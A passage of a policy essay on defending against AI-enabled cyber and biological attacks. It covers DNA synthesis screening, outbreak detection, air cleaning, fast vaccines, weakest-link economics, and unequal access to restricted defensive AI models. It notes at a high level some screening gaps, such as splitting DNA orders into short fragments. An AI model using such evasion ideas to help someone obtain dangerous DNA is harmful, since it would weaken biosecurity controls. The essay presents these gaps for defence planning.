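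For users, the more important sign is the gap between how long an attack takes and how long a fix takes to arrive. Firefox went from delivering fixes in a median of 19 days to updating roughly weekly, while an attack came to take only a day or two with an open model. If fixes arrive faster than attacks within the next year or two, defenders will have caught up on well-maintained software. The share of machines still vulnerable a month or two after a fix also matters. If it settled at 10%, there would always be easy targets, however quickly everyone else updated.

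Delivering fixes faster does not stop attacks that begin before a fix exists, as the first attempt on PHP did. If the share of such attacks grows, attackers are finding flaws before defenders do or learning of them from leaks, and it would help only if defenders found flaws earlier or kept them secret. A rise in successful attacks on hospitals and utilities, rather than on home media servers, would be a worse sign, because it would mean the harm was beginning to match the capability.

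In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the danger depends on how much searching attackers and defenders can do, so if tools improved at half the speed, the world would spend twice as long near the peak, where attackers have the most usable flaws. But habits such as weekly updates take time to spread, and a slower pace gives them that time. If the worst stretch lasts 18 months, as Clinton guesses, it would take up about half of a three-year interval but less than a fifth of an eight-year one. If new flaws arrive as fast as defenders remove old ones, a longer interval would only mean more years of exposure.

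## Whether defences against biological attack can be built in time

Biological defences take longer to deploy than software fixes. Mozilla can send a repaired Firefox to every user within days, at almost no cost per extra copy, whereas every person needs a separate dose of vaccine and every classroom needs its own clean air. Most of the spending also has to come before an attack, when voters see nothing in return. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, predicts that vaccines, antibody treatments and protective equipment will take years to develop and deploy, even if AI speeds up the research.

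Some people hope that the newest AI will always protect against older AI, for instance by designing vaccines against viruses that an earlier model helped someone build. Toner thinks this can work to some extent. It works less well in biology than in software because design is rarely the slow step, as Yudkowsky pointed out about vaccines.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Building a virus from scratch requires synthetic DNA and the virus's genetic sequence, which is usually public. The DNA for the poliovirus genome cost $300,000 when microbiologists first assembled it in 2002, and IFP estimates that it would now cost under $1,000. DNA sellers can screen orders by checking both the sequence and the customer before shipping. IFP's researchers compared screening with more than 200 other points of intervention, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. Almost every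 route to an engineered pathogen needs synthetic DNA, and an order for part of the smallpox genome reveals far more about a buyer than an order for pipettes.

It is hard to say how many orders sellers screen now. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, has estimated that about one order in five goes unscreened. But *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known sellers have screening that outsiders can identify. Both findings could be right if a few large sellers that screen take most of the orders. The number of sellers that screen probably matters more than the share of orders screened, since an attacker can choose where to buy.

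On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new DNA screening policy. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, from certified suppliers. Suppliers must check their customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software that the standards agency NIST has verified, and report flagged orders. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and institutions that break it can lose federal funding for up to five years.

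Private laboratories and individuals can still buy from anyone. The biologist Kevin Esvelt objects that an attacker could order many pieces shorter than 50 letters from different companies and join them, according to 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. The policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in laboratories, and it is unclear whether NIST will get the money to do its part. Bills to cover every US supplier are pending in both houses of Congress. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have signed a letter asking for such a law, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* describes screening as a "stopgap" until the government has a fuller strategy.

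AI has already made screening customers cheaper. In one study that IFP cites, checking a customer cost $1.18 with AI and $14.04 with a human reviewer, and the AI was at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so sellers now have much less excuse for not checking.

### What partial screening achieves

Jason Gammack, an executive at a DNA company, argues in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that one provider's failure can undermine everyone else's work. IFP disagrees. It worked with the biosecurity specialist Rocco Casagrande to model an attacker who places an order and, if a seller blocks it, may try again elsewhere.

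A much simpler version shows why partial screening can help. Let *c* be the share of providers that screen, *e* the chance that their screening catches a dangerous order, and *q* the chance that a blocked buyer gives up or police catch them. A buyer who picks a provider at random gets the DNA on any one attempt with probability *s* = 1 − *ce*. The chance of getting it eventually is

$$P=\frac{s}{s+(1-s)\,q}$$

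If *e* is 90% and *q* is 50%, raising coverage from 10% to 20% of providers lowers *P* from 95% to 90%, while raising it from 70% to 80% lowers *P* from 54% to 44%. In IFP's fuller model, too, screening brings little benefit until coverage passes 50 or 60%. IFP wants coverage above 80% by 2030. Even at 80% coverage, screening in the simple version reduces the danger by this route by only slightly more than half.

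The result depends heavily on *q*. If blocked buyers could always try again safely, *P* would be 100% unless coverage were perfect, so reporting suspicious orders to the police matters as much as refusing them. Buyers must also not know which companies skip screening, so IFP opposes public lists of those that do screen. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio tracker for cars. In cities that introduced LoJack, car theft fell sharply although fewer than 2% of cars had it. The comparison is a bit generous, because some would-be mass murderers don't fear prison as car thieves do. But a DNA order comes well before any attack, so a report could still lead police to them.

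### Finding an outbreak early

Infected people shed genetic material into sewers, often before they see a doctor, so laboratories can find an outbreak by testing wastewater. Some airports also collect swabs from arriving travellers or waste from aircraft. Many of these programmes look only for known pathogens and could miss an engineered one. *Metagenomic sequencing* reads all the genetic material in a sample and can reveal a new pathogen, but it costs more, and the pathogen may be only a tiny part of that material.

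If infections double every week, detecting an outbreak at 1,000 infections instead of a million gives about ten more weeks to respond. That is a lot of time for a fairly cheap system to provide, but it only helps if someone acts on the warning. The United States already has national wastewater monitoring, and extending it mostly requires machines, staff and steady funding. Funding is the weak point, as the Trump administration's 2026 budget request proposed cutting the programme from about $125 million a year to $25 million.

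AI may help analyse samples. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* mentions a start-up, Radical Numerics, which says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. The model would still depend on someone collecting samples.

### Masks and cleaner air

A good respirator filters out at least 95% of test particles, and its filtering doesn't depend on who made the virus. Governments can buy respirators now and store them, and reusable ones last for years. Buying one for each of 30 million essential workers at $30 each would cost $900 million. The main obstacle is that governments neglect stockpiles between emergencies. Early in 2020, the US national stockpile held only about 1% of the respirators that officials thought a severe pandemic would require.

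Air cleaning removes pathogens before people breathe them in, and it works whether or not they wear masks. Ventilation and filters do this already. *Far-ultraviolet light* (around 222 nanometres) damages airborne microbes but barely penetrates skin or the surface of the eye, so the lamps can run while people are in the room. In a 2022 experiment in a room-sized chamber, Ewan Eadie and colleagues found that five lamps lowered the steady level of airborne bacteria by 98.4%. The chamber's ventilation replaced its air three times an hour, and the lamps had the same effect as another 184 replacements an hour.

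Results from a chamber with a constant release of bacteria may not carry over to a crowded classroom, where someone may catch a virus from the next desk before the light can act. The lamps also produce some ozone, so rooms still need ventilation. The larger difficulty is the number of buildings, because lamps can't be deployed automatically like browser updates. Each owner has to buy, fit and maintain them. Without a law or a subsidy, covering most shared indoor space would probably take ten years or more.

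### Vaccines in 100 days

The first fully tested Covid vaccine won authorisation 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, wants to cut this to 100 days, a goal that the G7 countries backed in 2021. The plan is to do most of the work in advance. Researchers would develop and test a prototype vaccine for each family of dangerous viruses, then swap in the new sequence when an outbreak begins. Trial sites and factories would already be prepared.

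The 100 days end when a vaccine is ready for its first authorisation and for large-scale production, so most people would still be waiting for a dose. Low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate Covid coverage. Infections that double every week would grow about 20,000-fold in 100 days, but only 16-fold if masks, cleaner air and distancing lengthened the doubling time to 25 days. A fast vaccine therefore does far more good when other defences are already in place.

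The US has cut back one type of vaccine research while funding another. In August 2025 the health department began winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth almost $500 million. The mRNA method suits a 100-day target because a manufacturer needs only the new pathogen's sequence and can use the same production process each time. A few months earlier, the department had announced a programme of about $500 million for vaccines made from whole inactivated viruses, including a universal flu vaccine. A universal vaccine would be very valuable if it worked, because people could be vaccinated before an attack. But the method requires growing the virus, so it is poorly suited to a new pathogen.

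### Which defences fit the time available

In the fast case worked out earlier, takeover-capable AI arrives in mid-2029, so a defence programme that starts in January 2027 has about two and a half years. It has seven and a half years in the middle case and thirteen and a half in the slow-takeoff case. The lead times below are rough guesses, except for the screening dates.

| Defence | Time to wide use | Main cause of delay |
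| --- | --- | --- |
| Screening for federally funded US buyers | October 2027 | NIST's standards and budget |
| Screening by 80% of providers worldwide | 2030, if IFP's target holds | New laws in several countries |
| Stockpiled respirators | 1–2 years | Money |
| Wider wastewater and traveller sequencing | 1–3 years | Money and trained staff |
| 100-day vaccines for most virus families | 5–10 years | Trials and standby factories |
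| Air cleaning in most shared buildings | 10 years or more | Millions of separate installations |

A government that expects a fast takeoff should mostly buy masks, expand surveillance and enforce screening. Vaccine factories and air cleaning make more sense the longer the interval lasts, although installing lamps in hospitals and airports could help within a year or two.

Suppose a defence does nothing until it is finished, then stops 80% of attacks, and that the chance of an attack is the same every year. The share of the remaining risk that it removes is 0.8 × (*T* − *L*)/*T*, where *T* is the time left and *L* is the lead time:

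| Lead time | 2.5 years left | 7.5 years left | 13.5 years left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 48% | 69% | 74% |
| 5 years | 0% | 27% | 50% |
| 10 years | 0% | 0% | 21% |

The table understates the value of slow defences. The chance of an attack will probably rise as more people hold dangerous models, so protection matters more in the later years. The danger may also outlast the interval, so a vaccine factory that opens in 2032 could be useful even in the fast case.

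### Lasting defences and repeated responses

A defence that takes a long time to build is more worthwhile if it lasts. If clean indoor air stopped 80% of attacks with airborne pathogens from becoming epidemics, an annual epidemic risk of 1% from such attacks would fall to 0.2%, and the risk over ten years would fall from about 10% to 2%. Building owners would have to keep replacing the lamps that disinfect the air, but nobody would have to invent anything new after each attack. Clean air would not protect against pathogens that spread through food or mosquitoes.

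A vaccine made after an attack reduces deaths from that attack but does not make another one less likely. If such a response arrives in time in four cases out of five, the chance that it does so for all of three separate attacks is only about half. Each response also costs money and strains public patience, and Covid used up a good deal of both. Vaccine protection is also less durable than a software repair, because immunity can fade and a virus can mutate, whereas a repaired flaw normally stays repaired.

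### The reply that attack is slow too

These lead times matter less if attackers are also slow, and the physical obstacles that Kapoor and Narayanan emphasise remain even after a dangerous model's weights are public. IFP counts only about 200 companies that make gene-length DNA. Roughly 70% of them are in the United States, China and the EU, so laws in a few places would cover most of the supply. Controls on materials that held for five years could give vaccine developers much of the time they need, even if dangerous models spread within months.

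I think this is the best reason for optimism about biology, but the controls are already weakening. IFP published its strategy in June. By November, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) wrote for Sentinel Bio, in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, that new ways of assembling genomes from short fragments meant gene-length screening was no longer enough on its own. Many current screening methods may also fail against AI agents unless developers patch them. They still expect to succeed, but say they would stop prioritising screening if it became much less robust. Sentinel is now also working on controls for live pathogens and for contract and automated laboratories.

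Short fragments are harder to screen because up to five times as many companies make them, and a single fragment gives less evidence of its purpose. Existing tools can check pieces 30 letters long, but companies must share data to catch an order split between them. Benchtop machines need locks before they become common, and in June IFP knew of nobody working full-time on those locks. It counted fewer than 50 people worldwide working full-time on DNA security.

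Attackers' lack of skill may not last either. An analysis of the 2025 novice trial by SecureBio and RAND, which Homeland Security Newswire summarises, suggests that the novices struggled partly because the models gave them wrong advice, which better models could correct.

My guess is that controls on materials will work for years rather than decades, and only if governments extend them to short fragments and live pathogens. That would be long enough to build up stockpiles and surveillance, and perhaps vaccine factories if construction starts soon. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University has similar priorities. 王 reports that she supports screening but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help against natural pandemics.

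Most of the evidence needed to judge whether defences can be built in time is missing. Nobody has tested a 100-day vaccine against a surprise pathogen, or measured how many infections cleaner air prevents across a whole city. Repeating the novice trial with current models, and requiring participants to obtain their own materials, would show how much of the barrier is physical. The most relevant evidence on screening comes from studies in which researchers posed as attackers and tried to buy dangerous DNA, but several are secret because publishing them would show attackers which suppliers to try.

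## Countries with weak defences as a risk to all

Masks, clean air and quick software updates will reach some countries years before others. For some dangers, the delay mostly hurts the people still waiting. But a pathogen released in a country with few laboratories and little disease monitoring can also kill people in countries that have spent heavily on protection. How much the weakest countries' defences affect the safety of the rest depends on how national efforts combine.

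### Sums, best efforts and weakest links

The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways in which separate contributions can make up a shared protection. If country *i* contributes *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, the protection *X* that everyone gets can be

$$X=\sum_i x_i,\qquad X=\max_i x_i,\qquad\text{or}\qquad X=\min_i x_i$$

The benefit from cutting greenhouse gases depends on the sum of all countries' cuts, because a tonne counts the same wherever it is cut. A *best-effort good*, such as knowing how to make a vaccine, depends on the largest single contribution. American researchers developed both polio vaccines for Americans, and the rest of the world now uses them. A *weakest-link good* depends on the smallest contribution, which *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985) writes as *X* = min *x*<sub>*i*</sub>. A city wall, for example, protects the city only as well as its lowest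 stretch.

When everyone's protection depends on whoever contributes least, people should be least tempted to let others do the work, because anyone who falls short lowers the protection for everybody, themselves included. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found this pattern in experiments, with the most free riding in the best-effort case, where only the largest contribution counts.

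That result is less comforting when some members can't afford to contribute much. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the three cases to the reliability of computer systems and lets the cost of effort differ between members. With a weakest link, reliability depends on the member with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost, and nobody gains by doing more than that member does. If costs differ, a larger group is more likely to include someone with a very high cost of effort, so reliability falls as the group grows. If all members are identical, adding more changes nothing, so in this model the damage comes more from inequality between members than from selfishness.

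### One failure among 193 states

Suppose each of the 193 member states of the United Nations has a 99% chance of preventing any release of a pandemic pathogen from its territory during the interval. If these chances are independent, the probability that every state succeeds is 0.99<sup>193</sup>, or about 14%. If each state's chance is 99.9%, the probability is about 82%.

Real states differ, and the result then depends almost entirely on the weakest ones:

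| Chance for each of 183 stronger states | Chance for each of 10 weaker states | Chance that all 193 succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99.99% | 90% | 34% |
| 100% | 90% | 35% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 89% |

Perfecting the 183 stronger states gains one percentage point, while bringing the other ten up to 99% gains 55.

The example assumes that attackers are as common in weak states as in strong ones, which is doubtful. Most lone attackers probably act near home, and Righetti's estimates suggest that biologists with doctorates pose most of today's risk from individuals. These biologists live mainly in countries with many laboratories. An organised group could choose its base more freely, and would have good reason to pick a country where the police rarely check laboratories or DNA orders.

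### How the world got rid of smallpox

Disease eradication is the clearest case of a weakest link. The economist Scott Barrett gives the condition for it in *Global Disease Eradication*. Let *R*<sub>0</sub> be the number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. The disease dies out in a country once the immunised share of its population reaches 1 − 1/*R*<sub>0</sub>. This threshold is about 83% for polio, which has an *R*<sub>0</sub> of about 6, and above 90% for measles. Because infections cross borders, the disease is eradicated only once every country has reached the threshold, even if the world average is high. Smallpox, for example, came back to Botswana from South Africa after Botswana had eliminated it.

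In 1967 smallpox still killed 1.5 to 2 million people a year. Barrett compares the costs and benefits of eradicating it in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Eradication saved the world about $1.35 billion a year, of which at least $1 billion went to developing countries. Foreign donors paid about $98 million in total. With future savings discounted at 3% a year, the benefits were 459 times what the donors paid. According to Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*, the countries where smallpox was endemic spent another $200 million, and with all of that included, the benefits were still about 150 times the cost.

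The smallpox campaign still nearly failed. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) approved an initial budget of $50,000 per affected country by a margin of two votes. The intensified programme of 1967 received $2.4 million a year from compulsory contributions, according to Miller, Barrett and Henderson in *Control and Eradication*. Voluntary help eventually made up about two-thirds of the foreign money, but cash gifts from all donors came to less than $200,000 a year in the first seven years. They were still slow to arrive when smallpox survived only in the Horn of Africa.

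The last country with smallpox has a strong reason to eliminate it, because it can then stop vaccinating. Free riding by the affected countries therefore doesn't explain why some didn't eliminate it on their own. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett 2007) concludes that some countries lacked the capacity and needed help, which others were slow to finance. Money couldn't solve every problem, and the campaign may have succeeded only because of a break in Sudan's civil war.

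Protection against engineered pathogens is harder to finance than smallpox eradication, partly because eradication was a single investment that ended the cost of vaccination, while no country can ever stop guarding against a deliberate release. Barrett classes defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good and expects countries to underinvest in prevention. Each country gets only a fraction of the worldwide benefit and can't rely on the others, so it will tend to spend on limiting the damage at home, for instance by stockpiling vaccines.

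That is a sensible choice for a rich country, and it shows the limits of the comparison with smallpox. Eradicating smallpox required success in every country, and preventing a release likewise depends almost entirely on the country with the weakest defences. Once a release has happened, though, deaths in each country also depend a good deal on its own masks, hospitals and air filters.

### Which AI-enabled harms have a weakest link

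Contagious disease is the best example of how one country's weak defences put every country at risk. When one country finds an outbreak late, every other country loses weeks of warning too. Secrecy can cause such delays as well as poverty. China kept its SARS outbreak secret, and the disease spread around the world within weeks. The secrecy broke no rule, because the international health regulations of the time required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever.

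Most cyber damage stays close to the victim. If attackers shut down one small country's payment system, people elsewhere can usually still pay for groceries. But attackers also use hijacked machines in one country to hit targets in another. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of poorly secured cameras and routers around the world, and an attack using such machines made major American websites unreachable for hours. This danger grows with the total number of hijacked machines, so protection depends more on how many machines are secured worldwide than on how well the weakest country secures its own. Securing half of the world's cameras would reduce the danger roughly in proportion, even if one country secured none.

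Banking is closer to a weakest-link system because banks lend to one another and share suppliers. The IMF (2026) warned in May that attackers may target regions with weaker defences, and that developing countries may be disproportionately exposed because they have fewer resources. IMF officials also said the new AI models raise cyber risk to a possible "macro-financial shock". No such shock has happened, and a breach at a small bank would not normally spread far.

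Fixes to shared software are best-effort goods, so one capable defender can do more for a poor country than its government could do alone. When the official repair for October's PHP flaws left out older versions, the Czech programmer Ondřej Surý helped supply updates for those, as Sundararajan describes. Anyone still running an old version could use his work for free.

However, the best effort only produces the fix, and each owner still has to install it. Organisations with outdated systems or few technical staff may be slow to do so, according to IBTimes UK's *'Black October' Alert*. Some government agencies took their websites offline while they checked whether the flaws affected them.

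Best efforts also go mainly to problems that rich countries share. Barrett observes that a country will pay for a new vaccine on its own if its benefit exceeds the cost. This was true of the United States and polio, but it isn't true of any rich country for a disease found only in poor ones. In 2000, only about 10% of global research money went to the 90% of the world's disease burden that falls on its poorest people. The same could easily happen with software. OpenAI and Anthropic have much more reason to look for flaws in Firefox and Linux than in a tax system that a local contractor wrote for one government fifteen years ago.

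### Measuring national defences

The best-known measure of biological preparedness is the Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative compiles with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. In the 2021 edition, the average score across 195 countries was 38.9 out of 100. No country scored above 80, the threshold for the top band.

Covid damaged the index's reputation. In 2019 its compilers had ranked the United States first and Britain second, and both then suffered heavy losses, while New Zealand, in 35th place, had very few deaths in the first two years. The index covers laboratories, plans and laws, but not whether a government will use them. However, a 2023 study in *BMJ Global Health* that corrected for age and unreported deaths found that countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality, with the United States as an outlier.

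The Global Cybersecurity Index, from the UN's telecommunications agency, has a similar weakness. It scores countries on commitments such as laws, agencies and training, based largely on questionnaires that governments fill in. The 2024 edition put 46 countries in its top tier, including Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda as well as the United States. Those three governments have taken the subject seriously, but a top-tier ranking doesn't mean their hospitals are as hard to hack as American ones.

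Neither index is reliable enough to identify the ten weakest countries in the example above. Low scores are probably more informative than high ones, because a country without a suitable laboratory cannot identify an unusual virus, however determined its leaders are.

### Who received the restricted models in 2026

Access to the best defensive AI is easier to track. In April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations, mostly American. The only bank it named was JPMorgan Chase, but Retail Banker International reported that Bank of America was also testing the model from the start. Payment Expert (2026) understood that the first group included no institution based in Europe.

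Finance officials objected within days. Mythos dominated discussions at the IMF and World Bank spring meetings in Washington, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, called Anthropic responsible but said that no governance framework existed for such decisions. Several European officials pressed their American counterparts to share information, PYMNTS's *Global Finance Chiefs Call for Mythos Information Sharing* reports. Joachim Nagel, who heads Germany's central bank, argued that all institutions should have access.

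In May, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, persuaded Anthropic to brief the Financial Stability Board, a body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 countries. By then Anthropic had received many requests from around the world for briefings or access to its Mythos model. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos* (2026), Anthropic had agreed, at the White House's request, not to distribute the model more widely.

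The company then added about 150 organisations on 2 June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) puts the new total at about 200 and says the additions were in 15 countries, in fields such as power, healthcare and communications. Anthropic didn't name them. A report in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists 14 of the countries, citing one unnamed person. Eight are in Europe, including Germany, France and Sweden, and the others are Canada, Japan, South Korea, India, Australia and New Zealand. India is the only developing country on the list, and none of the 14 is in Africa or Latin America.

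When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, a nearly equal hacking model, anyone could download it. The time between each organisation's access and that release was its head start:

| Access from | Who got it | Head start before GLM-5.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 April | About 50 organisations, mostly American | More than four and a half months |
| 2 June | About 150 more, in 15 countries | Almost three months |
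| Late August | Everyone, including attackers | None |

A bank in Nairobi or La Paz was probably in the last row, unless another company gave it early access to a similar model. It still benefited from others' repairs to shared software, such as the 271 fixes to Firefox, but it had no chance to search its own systems first.

American institutions weren't guaranteed access either. The Federal Reserve helped convene the April meeting that warned bank chiefs about Mythos, yet it lacked access to the model for at least three months afterwards, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). Foreign users face the added risk that the US government can cut them off, as its order in June showed.

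During the IMF and World Bank meetings in October, Anthropic listed unequal access to cyber-defence tools among the risks to banks, alongside faster attacks and dependence on the same suppliers, according to bangkokbiznews' *Anthropic ย้ำรัฐต้องมีกฎคุมเอไอ หวั่นภัยไซเบอร์กระทบความเชื่อมั่นระบบการเงิน* (2026).

### Helping weak states without arming attackers

**Aid in kind**, such as masks, vaccines or filters, strengthens a country's defences without giving more people dangerous capability. A country also needs people who can grow and identify viruses, but each new high-security laboratory is another place from which a virus could escape, and its staff gain skills that an attacker would want. Sampling equipment and basic diagnostics seem a better first purchase than facilities for live pathogens.

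How donors pay matters as much as what they buy. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, requires industrial countries to contribute to a fund that covers poorer countries' extra costs. By 2006 the fund had raised $1.6 billion, and non-payment had not been a substantial problem. The smallpox campaign relied mostly on voluntary gifts and raised far less, even after adjusting for inflation. A disease-monitoring fund in which each donor owes a fixed share would probably do better than another round of pledges.

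**Shared detection** warns every country of an outbreak, but the country that reports it may suffer for doing so. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of Covid in November 2021, other governments banned flights from southern Africa within days. A promise of compensation would reduce the losses from reporting early. In cybersecurity the danger is leaks, since a software flaw known to officials in 100 governments is unlikely to stay secret until a patch is ready.

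Wider access to defensive models would give weak states the head start they lacked in April. But each added organisation gives attackers more employees and passwords to target. If each organisation had a 0.1% chance per year of letting an attacker use its account, the chance of at least one breach per year would be about 18% with 200 organisations and 86% with 2,000. A stolen account is much less serious than stolen model weights because the provider can close it, but an attacker could do a lot in a few days.

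A regional centre could run the model for many banks and utilities and send them only the repairs. That would keep the number of accounts small and suit organisations without staff who could use such a model well. The IMF, as quoted in The Tribune, asks for more information sharing and help with building capacity, and such a centre would provide some of both.

**Open-weight models** are the cheapest option, and a country can use them without anyone's permission. A ministry that downloads one keeps it even if the US or Chinese government later restricts access. But local criminals get the same model on the same day and can start attacking at once. The ministry first has to find someone to run the model, check the results, write repairs and persuade other departments to install them. Where skilled staff are the scarcest resource, an open model probably helps attackers more at first.

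The remedy that causes the least tension may be to make equipment safe before it reaches countries with weak defences. Limits on how much oil tankers could dump at sea failed for years because nobody could enforce them. In the 1970s governments instead agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water, which inspectors could check in any port. By November 2003 the agreement covered almost 97% of the world's tonnage. Barrett credits the design of the requirement for this, since a tanker that ports turn away is worth much less to its owner. Countries with large markets could similarly refuse routers that don't update themselves, or benchtop DNA printers without locks. Manufacturers would then have a reason to build one safe version for everyone. Prices might rise somewhat, and old equipment would stay in use for years.

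### Whether more time helps weak states

The earlier formula for growth in holders and defences used a single rate, *d*, for the whole world. When safety depends on the weakest defences, a high average rate can hide a serious danger. Suppose again that the hazard starts at 1% a year and the number of holders grows by 50% a year, and that half of the initial hazard comes through weak states. Strong states improve their defences by 70% a year. Weak states improve theirs by only 10% a year until effective help arrives, and by 70% a year after that.

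| When help reaches weak states | Chance of a catastrophe in 5 years | Chance in 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 3% | 4% |
| After 3 years | 7% | 11% |
| After 6 years | 9% | 26% |
| Never | 9% | 50% |

The second five years add only about one percentage point to the risk if weak states get help at the start, but about 41 points if they never get it, nearly all through those states. A longer interval therefore makes weak states safer only if protection reaches them before large numbers of attackers do.

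The record so far suggests that protection spreads more slowly than dangerous capability. Open models have recently matched the best closed ones at hacking within four to seven months. The intensified smallpox campaign took about ten years, from 1967 to the last natural case in 1977, even though the vaccine already existed. A similar effort starting in 2027 would finish around 2037, too late for the fast and middle takeoff cases and about three years before the end of the slow one. Helping only the ten or twenty weakest states could be faster, if donors agree on which states those are and their governments let the donors in.
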